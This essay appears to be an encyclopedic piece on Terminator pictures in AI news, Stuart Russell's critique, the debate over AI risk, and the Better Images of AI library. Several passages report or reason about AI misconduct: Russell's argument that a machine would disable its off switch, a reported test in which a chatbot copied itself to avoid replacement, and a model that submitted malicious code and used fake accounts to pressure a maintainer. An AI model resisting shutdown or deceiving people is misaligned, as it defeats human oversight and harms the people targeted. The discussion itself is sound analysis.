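# Terminator images on AI news stories, Stuart Russell's complaint and the Better Images of AI project

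## Terminator pictures on AI stories and Stuart Russell's objection

The Terminator, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, is the killing machine in a series of American science-fiction films that began in 1984. Under its human skin is a metal skeleton, whose red-eyed skull became a standard picture for news stories about artificial intelligence (AI). The machine fights for Skynet, a military computer network that tries to exterminate humanity. A columnist for the Tribune Chronicle (2023), an Ohio newspaper, retold the plot of the first film a week after scientists and technology executives issued a public warning about AI. In the column's summary, Skynet starts a nuclear war in 1997 and most of humanity dies. The grown son of Sarah Connor leads the survivors, and a soldier comes back from the future to protect her.

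Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that Terminator pictures mislead the public about what is dangerous in AI. Since 2021 a project called Better Images of AI has offered publishers free pictures to use instead. People who argue about this tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the pictures are inaccurate, whether they are common, and whether they change what anyone believes. An editor could easily publish an inaccurate picture that changes no one's beliefs.

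### The habit

Around 2015, when Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were both warning about AI, the American website Truthdig published *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?* with a still from *Terminator 3*. The reference was still in use in 2025, when Mind Matters published *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. The picture above the review is a stock image with "robots ai" in its file name.

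Those stories were about danger, but the website behind AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* collected cases where the robot was unrelated to the subject, such as an article about AI for small and medium-sized companies illustrated with R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, and a *Harvard Business Review* piece about AI and insurance. Its compilers thought these mismatches were harmless in themselves and often very funny.

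Journalists know about the habit of using Terminator pictures on AI stories. In October 2019, the week *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out, a BBC reporter asked AI researchers what they thought of the films. BBC News' *Why Terminator*, the resulting article, includes a complaint that news outlets had used Terminator stills on stories about fairly incremental breakthroughs. The article also has a picture of a Terminator, which the reporter acknowledged in the last line by asking readers whether they would have clicked without the killer robot.

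All of these are examples that somebody noticed, so they prove that the habit exists and nothing about how common it is.

### Russell's rule

Russell has spent his career in the field he criticises. He studied at Oxford, moved to California in the 1980s for his doctorate and stayed. With Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research, he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. Penguin, his publisher, says in its biography *Stuart Russell* that more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it. Russell asks editors to remove pictures of killer robots, but he also believes that AI could end very badly. His popular book *Human Compatible* (2019) warns that capable machines will do great harm if people give them objectives that leave out something people care about.

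One of Russell's personal grievances stems from a World Economic Forum meeting, a story Dihal (2020) highlighted in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of the book for *Physics Today*. Someone at the meeting asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. He guessed that it would come within his children's lifetime, and stressed that the remark was off the record. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had published an article quoting him, "complete with images of rampaging Terminator robots."

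By the autumn of 2019, Russell had a rule that he would not give an interview "until you agree not to put a Terminator on it". He told this to Danny Fortson, technology correspondent of *The Sunday Times*, who had come to interview him at his home in Berkeley, and explained that the media put one on anything to do with AI. Fortson's article, which the *New Zealand Herald* reprinted, ends by noting that *The Sunday Times* had recently illustrated its review of Russell's book with a Terminator robot.

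An even better example comes from around the same time, when Russell discussed the book on *Today*, the BBC's morning radio programme. BBC News' *AI could become 'an enemy of the human race' warns expert* reports that he told listeners the danger was machines becoming "too competent" at pursuing objectives that people had not thought through, rather than machines becoming conscious. He also complained about the Hollywood version, in which a machine spontaneously becomes conscious and decides that it hates human beings. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat covered the interview, including the complaint, in *Robots to Destroy Human Race, Expert Warns*, and illustrated the article with a picture of a robot on display at the premiere of *Terminator 3*.

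Russell made his argument more fully in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 account in Issues in Science and Technology of his years campaigning for a treaty. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Russell wrote that the media "persist in associating autonomous weapons with rampaging Terminator-style robots", and he blamed this for two mistakes. People think that the weapons are science fiction, and that the thing to worry about is Skynet becoming conscious, hating humans and trying to kill everyone, which in his view "has never been a real problem."

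The first mistake is to think that a real weapon is imaginary. Russell wrote that all the component technologies already existed by 2015, and that his robotics colleagues thought building such a weapon would take eighteen months at most. Someone who accepts that the weapon is real may still make the second mistake, which is to expect it to have a malicious mind. Here Russell compares the weapon to a chess program. Programmers write the code and press start, and from then on the program picks the moves, in positions that nobody has seen before. Autonomy in a weapon is the same thing, with "no mystery, no evil intent, no self-awareness". The weapon doesn't need to look like a man either. Russell's list of platforms already available in 2015 includes quadcopters, fixed-wing drones, self-driving tanks, armed boats and "even—if you must—skeletal humanoid robots."

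Russell blames news pictures for some of the confusion, but his own account supports this less than he seems to think. When he began advising on the subject, arms-control campaigners, including Human Rights Watch and twenty winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, were saying that autonomous weapons were twenty to thirty years away. Russell wrote that he could not fathom why. It seems unlikely that they based their estimate on news pictures. People can believe that a technology is remote for many other reasons, including a lack of technical advice.

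### *Slaughterbots*

Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he turned to film-making after a meeting with a very senior US Defense Department official. The official assured his visitors "with a straight face" that he had consulted his experts and that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Nobody in the room had been worried about that. Russell reasoned that if this man had no idea what the campaigners were talking about, probably no one else did either, and that a video would make it clear.

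The anecdote is good evidence that Skynet can get in the way of a serious discussion, even with someone who has access to expert advice. It is weaker evidence against news illustrations, because the official was thinking of the plot of a popular film. He could have learned it from the film without seeing a Terminator in a newspaper.

Russell wrote a one-page outline for *Slaughterbots*, but he says little of it survived. The production company, Space Digital, had the idea of building the film around a sales presentation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, paid for the film. In the film, which runs for just under eight minutes, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, dodges attempts to stop it and carries a small explosive charge. The drone flies at a mannequin and blows a hole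 in its skull. In later news reports, unknown attackers have used swarms of the drones against members of the US Congress and against university students in several countries. Every drone in the film is computer-generated.

Russell told Crowder that the point of the film, which contains no uprising and no machine that wants anything, was scale. An attack by ten thousand remotely piloted drones needs ten thousand pilots. Without pilots, anyone with the money can launch as many drones as they like, which in his view turns a small weapon into a weapon of mass destruction. In the later article, he imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and a million of them in a single shipping container.

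He showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, at a meeting of the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. It went on to draw millions of views online. Many of his AI colleagues took the sales presentation for a real one. The Russian ambassador, on the other hand, asked him angrily why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. So one of the diplomats Russell most needed to persuade made the first of the two mistakes with no Terminator in sight. (Russia, as Russell also records, opposed a ban, so the ambassador may not have been confused at all.)

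Fortson found the no-Terminator rule "a tad ironic" coming from the man behind this film, and remarked that Schwarzenegger would have been proud of it. I think most readers would feel the same, but Russell has never asked for less frightening pictures. He wants people to fear something that exists or soon could, and a cheap flying explosive meets that test better than a metal skeleton does. Fortson is still partly right, because *Slaughterbots* is also fiction, made to horrify, and experts disputed how realistic it was. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argued that December that armed forces were already working on ways to defeat small drones and that something as simple as chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell and three co-authors replied the next month that autonomous weapons could still plausibly become weapons of mass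 destruction.

Editors could instead have used a photograph of a real weapon, the Kargu drone, which would have been harder to object to. A Turkish manufacturer with government ties unveiled the Kargu in 2017. The current version is about the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. According to a 2021 United Nations report that Russell cites, Kargus hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

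Russell also credits *Slaughterbots* with a "pleasing side effect": stills from it gradually began to replace Terminators in media illustrations of autonomous weapons. This is his impression, given without a count of pictures before and after, and he had an obvious reason to notice his own film. It may well be true of the coverage he was reading, since journalists writing about the film would naturally have used its stills. But any shift was far from complete. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024), a post from the AutoNorms research project, describes metallic humanoids holding weapons, pressing nuclear buttons and marching in ranks, some plainly recalling the Terminator. That is also an impression, but it comes from people who look at such pictures as part of their work, seven years after the film.

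### Agreement from people who disagree

Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI research laboratory, noticed a decline in Terminator pictures before Russell did. In October 2017, a few weeks before *Slaughterbots* premiered, he told the technology site The Verge that it used to be impossible to find a press article on AI without a Terminator on it. "It was always Terminator, 100 percent", he said, and he was glad to be seeing less of it. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* quoted the remark with some mockery. LeCun was talking about AI stories in general, not only the stories about weapons that Russell had in mind, so the two observations are compatible. But if LeCun was right, editors had started to tire of the picture before Russell suggested an alternative.

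The two men agree on little else here. LeCun thought the fear itself was silly. He told The Verge that AI was "not even close to a rat" in general intelligence and posed no danger in the immediate or even the medium term. Two years later, in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) added a reason that didn't depend on timing. He argued that AI lacks the survival instinct that leads living things to dominate others, because it never had to evolve.

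Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the opposite end of the debate, is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he said that "all of us on all sides of this issue are annoyed" with journalists who insist on a Terminator for every article. He added that nobody on his side thinks computer chips will break the laws of physics and spontaneously start wanting to hurt people. His own fear was that it is technically hard to give a machine a particular goal and have it keep that goal. He is still worried. In *Can We Survive AI?*, Harris (2025) interviewed him and his colleague Nate Soares about why they believe superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity.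 They were there to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Mind Matters reviewed a month later with the Terminator in the headline.

The Future of Life Institute, which had paid for *Slaughterbots*, agrees with Yudkowsky in milder language. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the institute, describes the typical article about the rise of the robots, accompanied by an evil-looking machine carrying a weapon. The author jokes that such articles are impressive because they neatly sum up the scenario that AI researchers do *not* worry about. The author identifies three misconceptions in that scenario, about consciousness, evil and robots, and sympathises with roboticists who feel that the tabloids have demonised them with metal monsters and "red shiny eyes."

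These critics all dislike the picture, but for different reasons. LeCun thinks it makes people afraid of something that is not going to happen. Russell, Yudkowsky and the institute think it points people at the wrong danger, and Russell adds that it can leave readers not worried enough, because it lets them dismiss a real danger as a film plot. Both effects could occur, in different people or about different subjects. But none of these critics offered any evidence about readers beyond their own experience.

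The researchers in the 2019 BBC article mostly leaned towards LeCun's view. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook said uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". Two of the others still saw some use in the film for making people think about military AI, the area where Russell sees the damage. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought it might make people consider what future wars will look like, and Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, said it was good to get people thinking about autonomous weapons. Lawrence considered the stills on news stories clickbait, and Bryson skipped over them like adverts. She wanted journalists to show the office cubicles of the people who build AI.

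Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern machine learning possible, told the same reporter that the Terminator films' picture of AI didn't match how engineers build AI systems. The best systems of 2019 could not have controlled the body of a mouse, and Bengio also objected that "we are very far from super-intelligent AI systems". He said there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence.

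Bengio has since changed his mind about how far off superintelligence is. In 2023 BBC News' *AI threats* reported that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three so-called godfathers of AI, were worried about a threat to humanity, while the third, LeCun, dismissed such prophecies as nonsense. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that tries to design AI which will not deceive people or resist their control. He could still believe that engineers do not build AI the way the films imagine, but no longer that superintelligence is very far off, and much of the case against the pictures in 2019 had rested on that second claim. Russell's case did not rest on it, because the weapons he was talking about needed only a camera, a small charge and software that already existed.

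## Does the Terminator misrepresent the danger from AI?

A reader who sees a Terminator above a story about AI could take four ideas from it: that a dangerous AI has a robot body, that it has to be conscious, that it attacks people because it hates them, and that the danger is fictional. Some of these ideas could be true and others false. An armed drone, for instance, has a body but no feelings about anyone.

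### The body and the mind

Some dangerous AI does have a body, such as the autonomous weapons Russell warns about, which have to fly or drive to their targets. But software can also do harm without a body. The Future of Life Institute argues that a superintelligent machine would need only an internet connection to cause harm, because it could outsmart financial markets or pay people to unknowingly do its physical work.

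In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a model that submitted malicious code to a software project during a cybersecurity test that July. The model also created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting the code. The incident caused no harm, but the model had used only software to target real people who had nothing to do with the test.

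Skynet, the main villain of the films, has no body either, so an editor who wanted to show it would have to use a photograph of the servers it runs on.

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet starts a war after becoming self-aware on 29 August 1997. Russell thinks that real AI could be dangerous without being conscious. He told Fortson that nobody has any idea what consciousness is or how it works in people, and that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give the money back because he wouldn't know where to start. He told BBC listeners that same autumn that he was worried about AI's competence.

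The Future of Life Institute makes the same point with a driverless car. If the car runs someone over, it makes no difference to the victim whether the car felt anything. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing, though some people argue that a machine can't have goals without consciousness. People can therefore worry about what machines might do without first settling whether machines will ever be conscious.

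### An objective with something missing

If the machine doesn't hate anyone, why would it hurt people? Russell's explanation starts from the way engineers normally build AI, which he calls the standard model. He set it out in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an essay that he adapted from *Human Compatible* for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. (The magazine illustrated it with a robot hand holding a human skull, which is not, strictly speaking, a Terminator.)

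When people give a machine a fixed objective, they leave something out, because they can't write down everything they care about. The machine looks for the best way to achieve the objective and gives no weight to whatever is missing. A weak machine makes modest plans, and people can usually correct the mistake before much happens. A more capable machine finds more effective plans, so it achieves the objective more completely and does more harm in the process.

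In the book, Russell imagines telling such a machine to cure cancer. In the passage that Fortson quotes, the machine reads all of the biomedical literature within hours and comes up with millions of promising but untested compounds. It needs patients to test them on, and waiting for people to fall ill would be slow. A few weeks later, it has given everybody alive several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to find a cure.

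The machine hasn't malfunctioned, and it may well find the cure. The instruction didn't forbid giving people cancer, because nobody would think to tell a human researcher that. A weaker system with the same instruction would have been harmless, because it would have read papers and suggested compounds but had no means of giving anyone a tumour.

A rule against causing tumours would fix only this case. Russell also imagines a machine that people ask to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. To prevent this, people would have had to think of a rule about oxygen in advance. He compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold without considering his food or his family.

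The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that the machine may understand this well, but the problems are "none of its concern" because nobody put them in its objective. He is relying on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses that are divisible by 17.

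That is a good answer to Brooks, but the cancer story still assumes a machine with a single fixed objective and enormous power over the physical world, and people may never build one. Russell also gives a more modest, present-day example. He says that social media algorithms designed to get people to click learned to change users' preferences so that they would click more, with disastrous consequences for democracy. He asserts this in the essay without demonstrating it, but it is at least the right type of danger, because it doesn't depend on the algorithms hating anyone.

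Russell's remedy is meant to address this problem rather than hatred of humans. He would give machines the vague goal of being helpful to humans, and they would have to work out what that means by asking questions and watching what people do. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here* (2026), he has been saying since the 1990s that a relatively straightforward change of approach would reduce the risk.

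### Why a machine might protect its off switch

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected the fear itself in *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution, but that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate any more than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and AI never went through natural selection. They also pointed to elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. Female elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight over mates, which suggests that domination has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun and Zador did expect AI to disrupt the economy and to be used in weapons, but they wrote that superintelligent robots would remain under human command even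 if they fought World War III.

Russell would agree with LeCun and Zador that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. He disagrees with them about what a machine will do on the way to its goal. LeCun had often said that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone built it in. Russell answered in the *IEEE Spectrum* essay that nobody needs to build it in, because a machine that is switched off can't achieve its objective, whatever the objective is. Avoiding shutdown is then an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal.

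Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch a cup of coffee, and the only thing that could stop it is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. If it can disable the switch without hindering the task, it is certain to succeed. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan for meeting that objective, and would be even if the chance of a shutdown were one in a million. The same is true if the robot's only objective is to calculate digits of pi.

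The words "at no cost" matter a lot, however. If tampering with the switch takes time, might fail or might provoke people into destroying the robot, the robot could do better by leaving it alone. Designers could also write respect for the switch into the objective, but they would again face the original problem of leaving nothing out.

Russell thinks a superintelligent machine would find a way round these difficulties. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 essay for *Scientific American*, he mocked people who say we can just switch such machines off, as if the machines were "too stupid to think of that possibility". His argument is persuasive for a machine far more intelligent than people, but has little bearing on a weaker one. Still, LeCun and Zador's essay doesn't answer it, because they rule out only natural selection as the origin of a drive to survive, and Russell's argument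 relies on a different origin.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answers Russell's argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She says that a person who goes to get someone a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the resources in the world and making sure that nobody can stop them. She concludes that the argument relies on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. She is right about people, but they also want to keep their friends and stay out of prison, and Russell is talking about a machine whose objective omits all such concerns. Mitchell's objection works better as a reason to doubt that real systems will be so single-minded.

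The same essay re-examines a story that Hinton told in a lecture in July 2025, about a chatbot that learned researchers were going to replace it and copied itself to another server. Hinton took this as a sign that it really didn't want to be shut down. According to the essay, transcripts from the testers, Apollo Research, show that they had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and that "nothing else matters". They also gave it an email that spelled out how it might copy itself. So the story is poor evidence that chatbots have developed a will to live. But the instrumental argument doesn't assume a will to live. It predicts that a machine with one goal and nothing else to weigh against it will try to avoid shutdown, as this chatbot did with a great deal of help from the testers.

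Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist also quoted in the essay, thinks a machine would need a body to care about its own survival. By "body" he means a system that, like a living thing, has interdependent parts and must keep itself going, rather than a humanoid shape. Such a machine would put its own existence before anyone's tasks, and might ask to postpone the work. Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but a machine could disable its off switch without caring about anything.

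### What Skynet wanted

Russell's critics can point out that Skynet, too, is trying to avoid being switched off. *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not* makes this case at length. It is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for debating how to do the most good, by a pseudonymous writer, skluug, who claims no relevant expertise. In the first film, Skynet starts the war because it "saw all people as a threat". In the second, the people in charge panic when the system becomes self-aware and try to switch it off, and Skynet fights back. Neither explanation involves hatred. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine makes an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague.

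People who don't share skluug's fears read the story the same way. LeCun and Zador describe the standard science-fiction plot as one in which an intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes Skynet's war as a pre-emptive move to stop humans from shutting it down. So Russell has the plot wrong when he complains about a Skynet that hates people. The robot in the picture doesn't hate anyone either, since Schwarzenegger plays it without emotion.

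skluug thinks that denying the likeness is misleading. In March 2021 a podcast host played a clip from *Terminator 2* to the journalist Kelsey Piper and asked whether the danger was real. Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and called the idea of robots with a deep loathing for humanity ridiculous. skluug would have said yes, apart from the time travel. People who worry about AI believe that machines may become more powerful than humans and may not share human goals, and in skluug's view the films are plausible for the same two reasons. If a speaker says it isn't like the Terminator and then describes something that sounds exactly like it, the audience will wonder what they have misunderstood. The speaker has also thrown away a reference that the audience already had.

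The post concedes some differences. Nobody expects a time-travelling assassin, although skluug doubts that anyone who asks about the Terminator has that part in mind. The war in the films is a fairly even fight, whereas people would not have much of a chance against a superintelligent machine, so a real conflict would be "worse than Terminator". Some researchers also think that a single system suddenly turning on humanity is not the most likely catastrophe. skluug discusses one of them, Paul Christiano, who has described AI systems gaining influence over a society that has come to rely on them. But Christiano has said that this influence includes control of the military, which brings his account closer to the films.

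### Fiction, and a picture on its own

The last of the four ideas is that the danger is only a story. This is false for autonomous weapons if the United Nations report on Kargu drones in Libya is correct. Nobody yet knows whether a machine could wipe out humanity, and a film about it is not evidence either way. Piper worried that people who think of the film will find the whole subject ridiculous. skluug replies that people find the film silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and that anyone who believes this could happen will sound silly at first, even if they avoid comparing it to the film.

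In skluug's view, films can even help. The post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out while efforts to prepare for asteroids were winning political support. But people had also seen news reports of a real comet hitting Jupiter, and Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

skluug wins the argument about the plot. Russell's rule for interviewers, though, concerned the picture on the article, and a metal skull shows none of the plot. It doesn't show the network, or the people trying to pull the plug, or any reason for the attack. Someone who knows the films could supply all that from memory, but Russell has had to discuss Skynet for years and he remembers it as hatred. Glowing red eyes and bared teeth look malicious whatever the script says, although only experiments on readers could establish how many people take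 them that way. Piper had time on the podcast to explain which parts of the film were realistic. She could have answered yes, as skluug wanted, and Russell would still have had good reason to keep the skull off his interviews.

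## The Better Images of AI project

### Why picture desks choose robots

AI is difficult to photograph. A newspaper can send a photographer to the courthouse for a story about a trial, but for a story about a language model the obvious choices are a chatbot on a screen or its developer's logo. Marina Adami, a journalist at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, admitted in her introduction to the institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?* that she had used robots and lines of code on her own articles, and wrote that abstract robots look like a safe option. The piece is an interview with Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who wants newsrooms to stop using robot images.

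Mustaklem didn't blame her. Most journalists presumably rely on stock images, which publishers license from libraries, and the libraries mostly have blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code. "That's all that's available," she said. Reporters rarely have a say in the picture anyway, because a separate department handles it, often close to deadline. The person choosing may know little about the story except that it involves AI.

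The way stock pictures are sold makes this worse. Most AI pictures on the big sites come from anonymous contributors who sell them cheaply and need them to appear near the top of the search results. A contributor who hopes to earn a little from the keyword "artificial intelligence" is safer drawing another robot, which the site's software and customers will recognise, than trying something new. Many publishers have contracts with these sites. An editor who looks for ideas on Google instead will mostly find pictures that other news sites have already used.

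Writing for Getty Images, one of the largest agencies, Michalska (2022) said in *From Humanoid to Human* that technology brands repeat the same visual ideas because AI is invisible, and that giving it a face or a body was a simple way to demystify it. According to her figures, the European tech industry's demand for AI pictures had grown 34 times in five years. The humanoids popular in 2016 had given way by 2021 to data flows, holographic brains and glowing motherboards. Nearly eight in ten of the pictures were futuristic concepts in blue, and most had no people in them. Readers learn no more about AI from these pictures than from pictures of robots. The shift away from humanoids fits LeCun's impression in 2017 that he was seeing fewer Terminators, although Michalska was writing about companies' marketing, and newspapers may have been slower to change.

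Researchers have also helped keep robot images in use. LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022), a post by two people involved in Better Images of AI, mentions humanoid robots in the hallways at open days and the marketing pictures on researchers' own blogs.

### A library to choose from

Daniel Leufer's website AI Myths, an earlier attempt to fix this, had a simple rule that editors should only use a picture of a humanoid robot if the article was explicitly about humanoid robots. Its compilers collected pictures of robots that were irrelevant to the story, and others that they thought were terrible in any setting. Some of these robots had breasts, and others were typing, wearing headphones or using calculators, although a robot could have all of these functions built in. The site recommended *Is Seeing Believing*, a project whose organisers had asked artists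 for alternatives, but editors on deadline still needed somewhere to download alternative images.

Better Images of AI opened its library on 14 December 2021. Price (2021), in *New Resource*, reprinted the project's announcement that day. A British non-profit called We and AI would coordinate the work. BBC Research and Development contributed research, development and artistic advice. The academic partner was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The founding supporters, who were to advise on the pictures, included the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

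Tania Duarte founded We and AI after 30 years in consultancy, business and marketing, according to her Tech Policy Press biography. The organisation dates from 2020 and relies on volunteers. It mainly aims to give the public, especially people who currently have little influence over AI, more say in whether and how AI is used. The picture library is one of several projects with that aim.

Much of what is known about the project's finances and reach comes from *Better Images of AI*, a public grant record kept by the government funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). BBC staff worked on the project in their paid hours, gave technical support for the website and found journalists to take part in discussions. In 2022 the Arts and Humanities Research Council paid for a year of research at Cambridge, led by Kanta Dihal, who had reviewed Russell's book for *Physics Today*.

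Later funding was for specific batches of pictures. AI4Media, a European research consortium, paid three artists in 2023, and the BBC paid for work by an artists' collective. At the start of that year, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), the guide that came out of the Cambridge research, reported that people were asking for more pictures and guidance than the project had the money to provide.

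### Objections that go beyond Russell's

Dihal and Duarte agree with Russell that pictures of androids with guns mislead people about what autonomous weapons look like. But most of their objections would also apply to pictures of friendly robots.

One objection to pictures of robots is that they hide the people responsible. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application. Somebody at the bank chose the software and somebody else built it, but a picture of a robot at a desk makes it look as if the machine decided on its own. Dihal and Duarte want pictures to include the people involved, from software engineers to the workers who label the data that AI systems learn from.

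Dihal and Duarte also object that human-looking machines exaggerate what AI can do. A picture of a robot solving equations on a blackboard implies that the software thinks as a person does, but they write that AI "does not 'think', it is a programme executing algorithms." This part of their case has become weaker because they described AI technologies as highly specialised. That was already doubtful in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and is plainly wrong about today's chatbots, which can write essays, translate and program. Their objection about responsibility doesn't have this weakness, because a company remains answerable for its product however capable the product is.

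The pictures also carry assumptions about gender, ethnicity and religion. Dihal and Duarte argue that pictures of white robots associate intelligence with white people, and that pictures of men in suits suggest such men are supposed to be in charge. They think the common picture of a robot's finger touching a human one, which copies Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, makes AI look like a god and flatters its developers. AI Myths cites the researcher Beth Singler, who found 79 versions of this picture. The human hand was white in all of them and male in all but one.

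The project and Russell disagree sharply about fear of AI. Dihal and Duarte think that humanoid robots "sow misplaced fears about AI overthrowing or replacing humans" and distract people from current problems. *Co-creating better images of AI* (Rees, 2023), a report on one of the project's workshops, lists "various iterations of the extinction of humanity" among the misleading clichés. Russell doesn't think the fear is misplaced, but he thinks people have the wrong idea of how the disaster would happen. An editor who followed the project's advice would satisfy his rule about Terminators, but the advice comes from people who are closer to LeCun on whether the public should worry about a takeover at all.

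### What is in it

Anyone can download pictures from Better Images of AI for free if they credit them as the Creative Commons licence requires. Artists made most of the early pictures on commission or donated them. At a workshop in London in July 2023, more than 50 people, including technologists and local government staff, made their own pictures, and the project added several to its library.

The guide lists things for artists and editors to avoid, including brains, descending code, science fiction references and the colour blue. One participant in the research, a researcher from Nigeria, had tried to imagine an illustration for a report on African women in AI and "couldn't think of anything beyond brains and neurons and blue." The guide also sets out four principles. Honesty means showing what a system can do "and nothing more", so an article about medical AI shouldn't have a humanoid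 with a stethoscope. Humanity means showing people working with the technology. Necessity means asking whether the picture has to show AI, since a story about AI in farming can have a picture of a farm. Specificity means finding out which kind of AI the story is about.

*Braided Networks 1*, by Jazmin Morris, could be an answer to her. It shows a young brown woman with golden-brown cornrows looking off to the left. On top of the cornrows, more braids run straight between round knots of hair, like the lines between dots in a diagram of a neural network, the type of software behind most modern AI. The braids represent the craft and complexity inside such a network. In *Data is a Mirror of Us*, a collage by Anne Fehres and Luke Conroy, mirrors reflect a variety of human figures to show that the data in AI systems comes from people.

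In late 2024 the project held a competition, funded by the Cambridge Diversity Fund, for pictures about the history of diversity in AI education at the University of Cambridge. AIhub's *Public competition for better images of AI* (2025) announced the winners. Reihaneh Golpayegani won with *Women and AI*, based on Virginia Woolf's argument that a woman needs money and a room of her own to write fiction. The runner-up was Janet Turra's *Ground Up and Spat Out*, a collage that depicts a language model as a meat grinder, chopping up words and pictures from the internet and spitting them out.

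Turra called her collage a "tongue-in-cheek dig", and it takes a side in the disagreement over whether a language model is only a grinder. Other titles in the library include *Power/Profit* and *Models Built From Fossils*. An editor who stops using Terminator images because they prejudge the story could reasonably have the same worry about some of the replacements.

### 261,000 uses

The library grew to 36 pictures during the Cambridge research. In November 2023 the project released 30 more and publicised one each day. According to the project's entry in the UKRI record, publishers have used its pictures an estimated 261,000 times.

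This number comes from a March 2024 Google News search for "better images of AI", which returned 261,000 results. According to the entry, all of them displayed at least one picture from the library. The search was reasonable, because the licence requires a credit and the credit normally includes the project's name. But nobody can have opened 261,000 pages to check. Google's totals are rough estimates, and they can count the same article more than once or include articles that only discuss the project. A true figure of 261,000 would mean an average of more than 300 uses a day from a library that opened with a few pictures and had 66 after two years. The search would also have missed any publisher who left out the credit, so the real number could in principle be higher, but it is probably much lower.

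Even an accurate total wouldn't show how many AI stories still had robots on them, or what editors would have chosen without the library. The individual cases in the UKRI record are better evidence. They include regular use by *Time*, *The Independent* and *The Washington Post*. In another case, the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, decided to replace a human-looking picture of AI after reading the guide. Someone from the House of Lords reported that a colleague had just finished an animation to launch an inquiry into autonomous weapons. She said the guide would have been very helpful but had come too late.

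The project has continued on a small scale. In January 2025, AIhub (2025) reported on Archival Images of AI, in which the design group AIxDESIGN and a Dutch media archive showed people how to make their own pictures from old ones. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *We and AI*, a directory entry last updated in September 2026, still describes We and AI as an active volunteer organisation and the library as one of its key projects. We and AI's home page, *To increase public power in AI decision making*, also mentions a database of AI metaphors that the group is building.

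### DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs a similar but much better-funded project called *Visualising AI*. The company says it commissions artists from around the world, who talk to its scientists, engineers and ethicists, to counter "archaic representations of AI". The pictures are free on the photo sites Unsplash and Pexels. West and Pearl (2023), two of the company's designers, reported more than 100 million views and 850,000 downloads. These figures measure something different from the 261,000, since someone can download a picture and never publish it.

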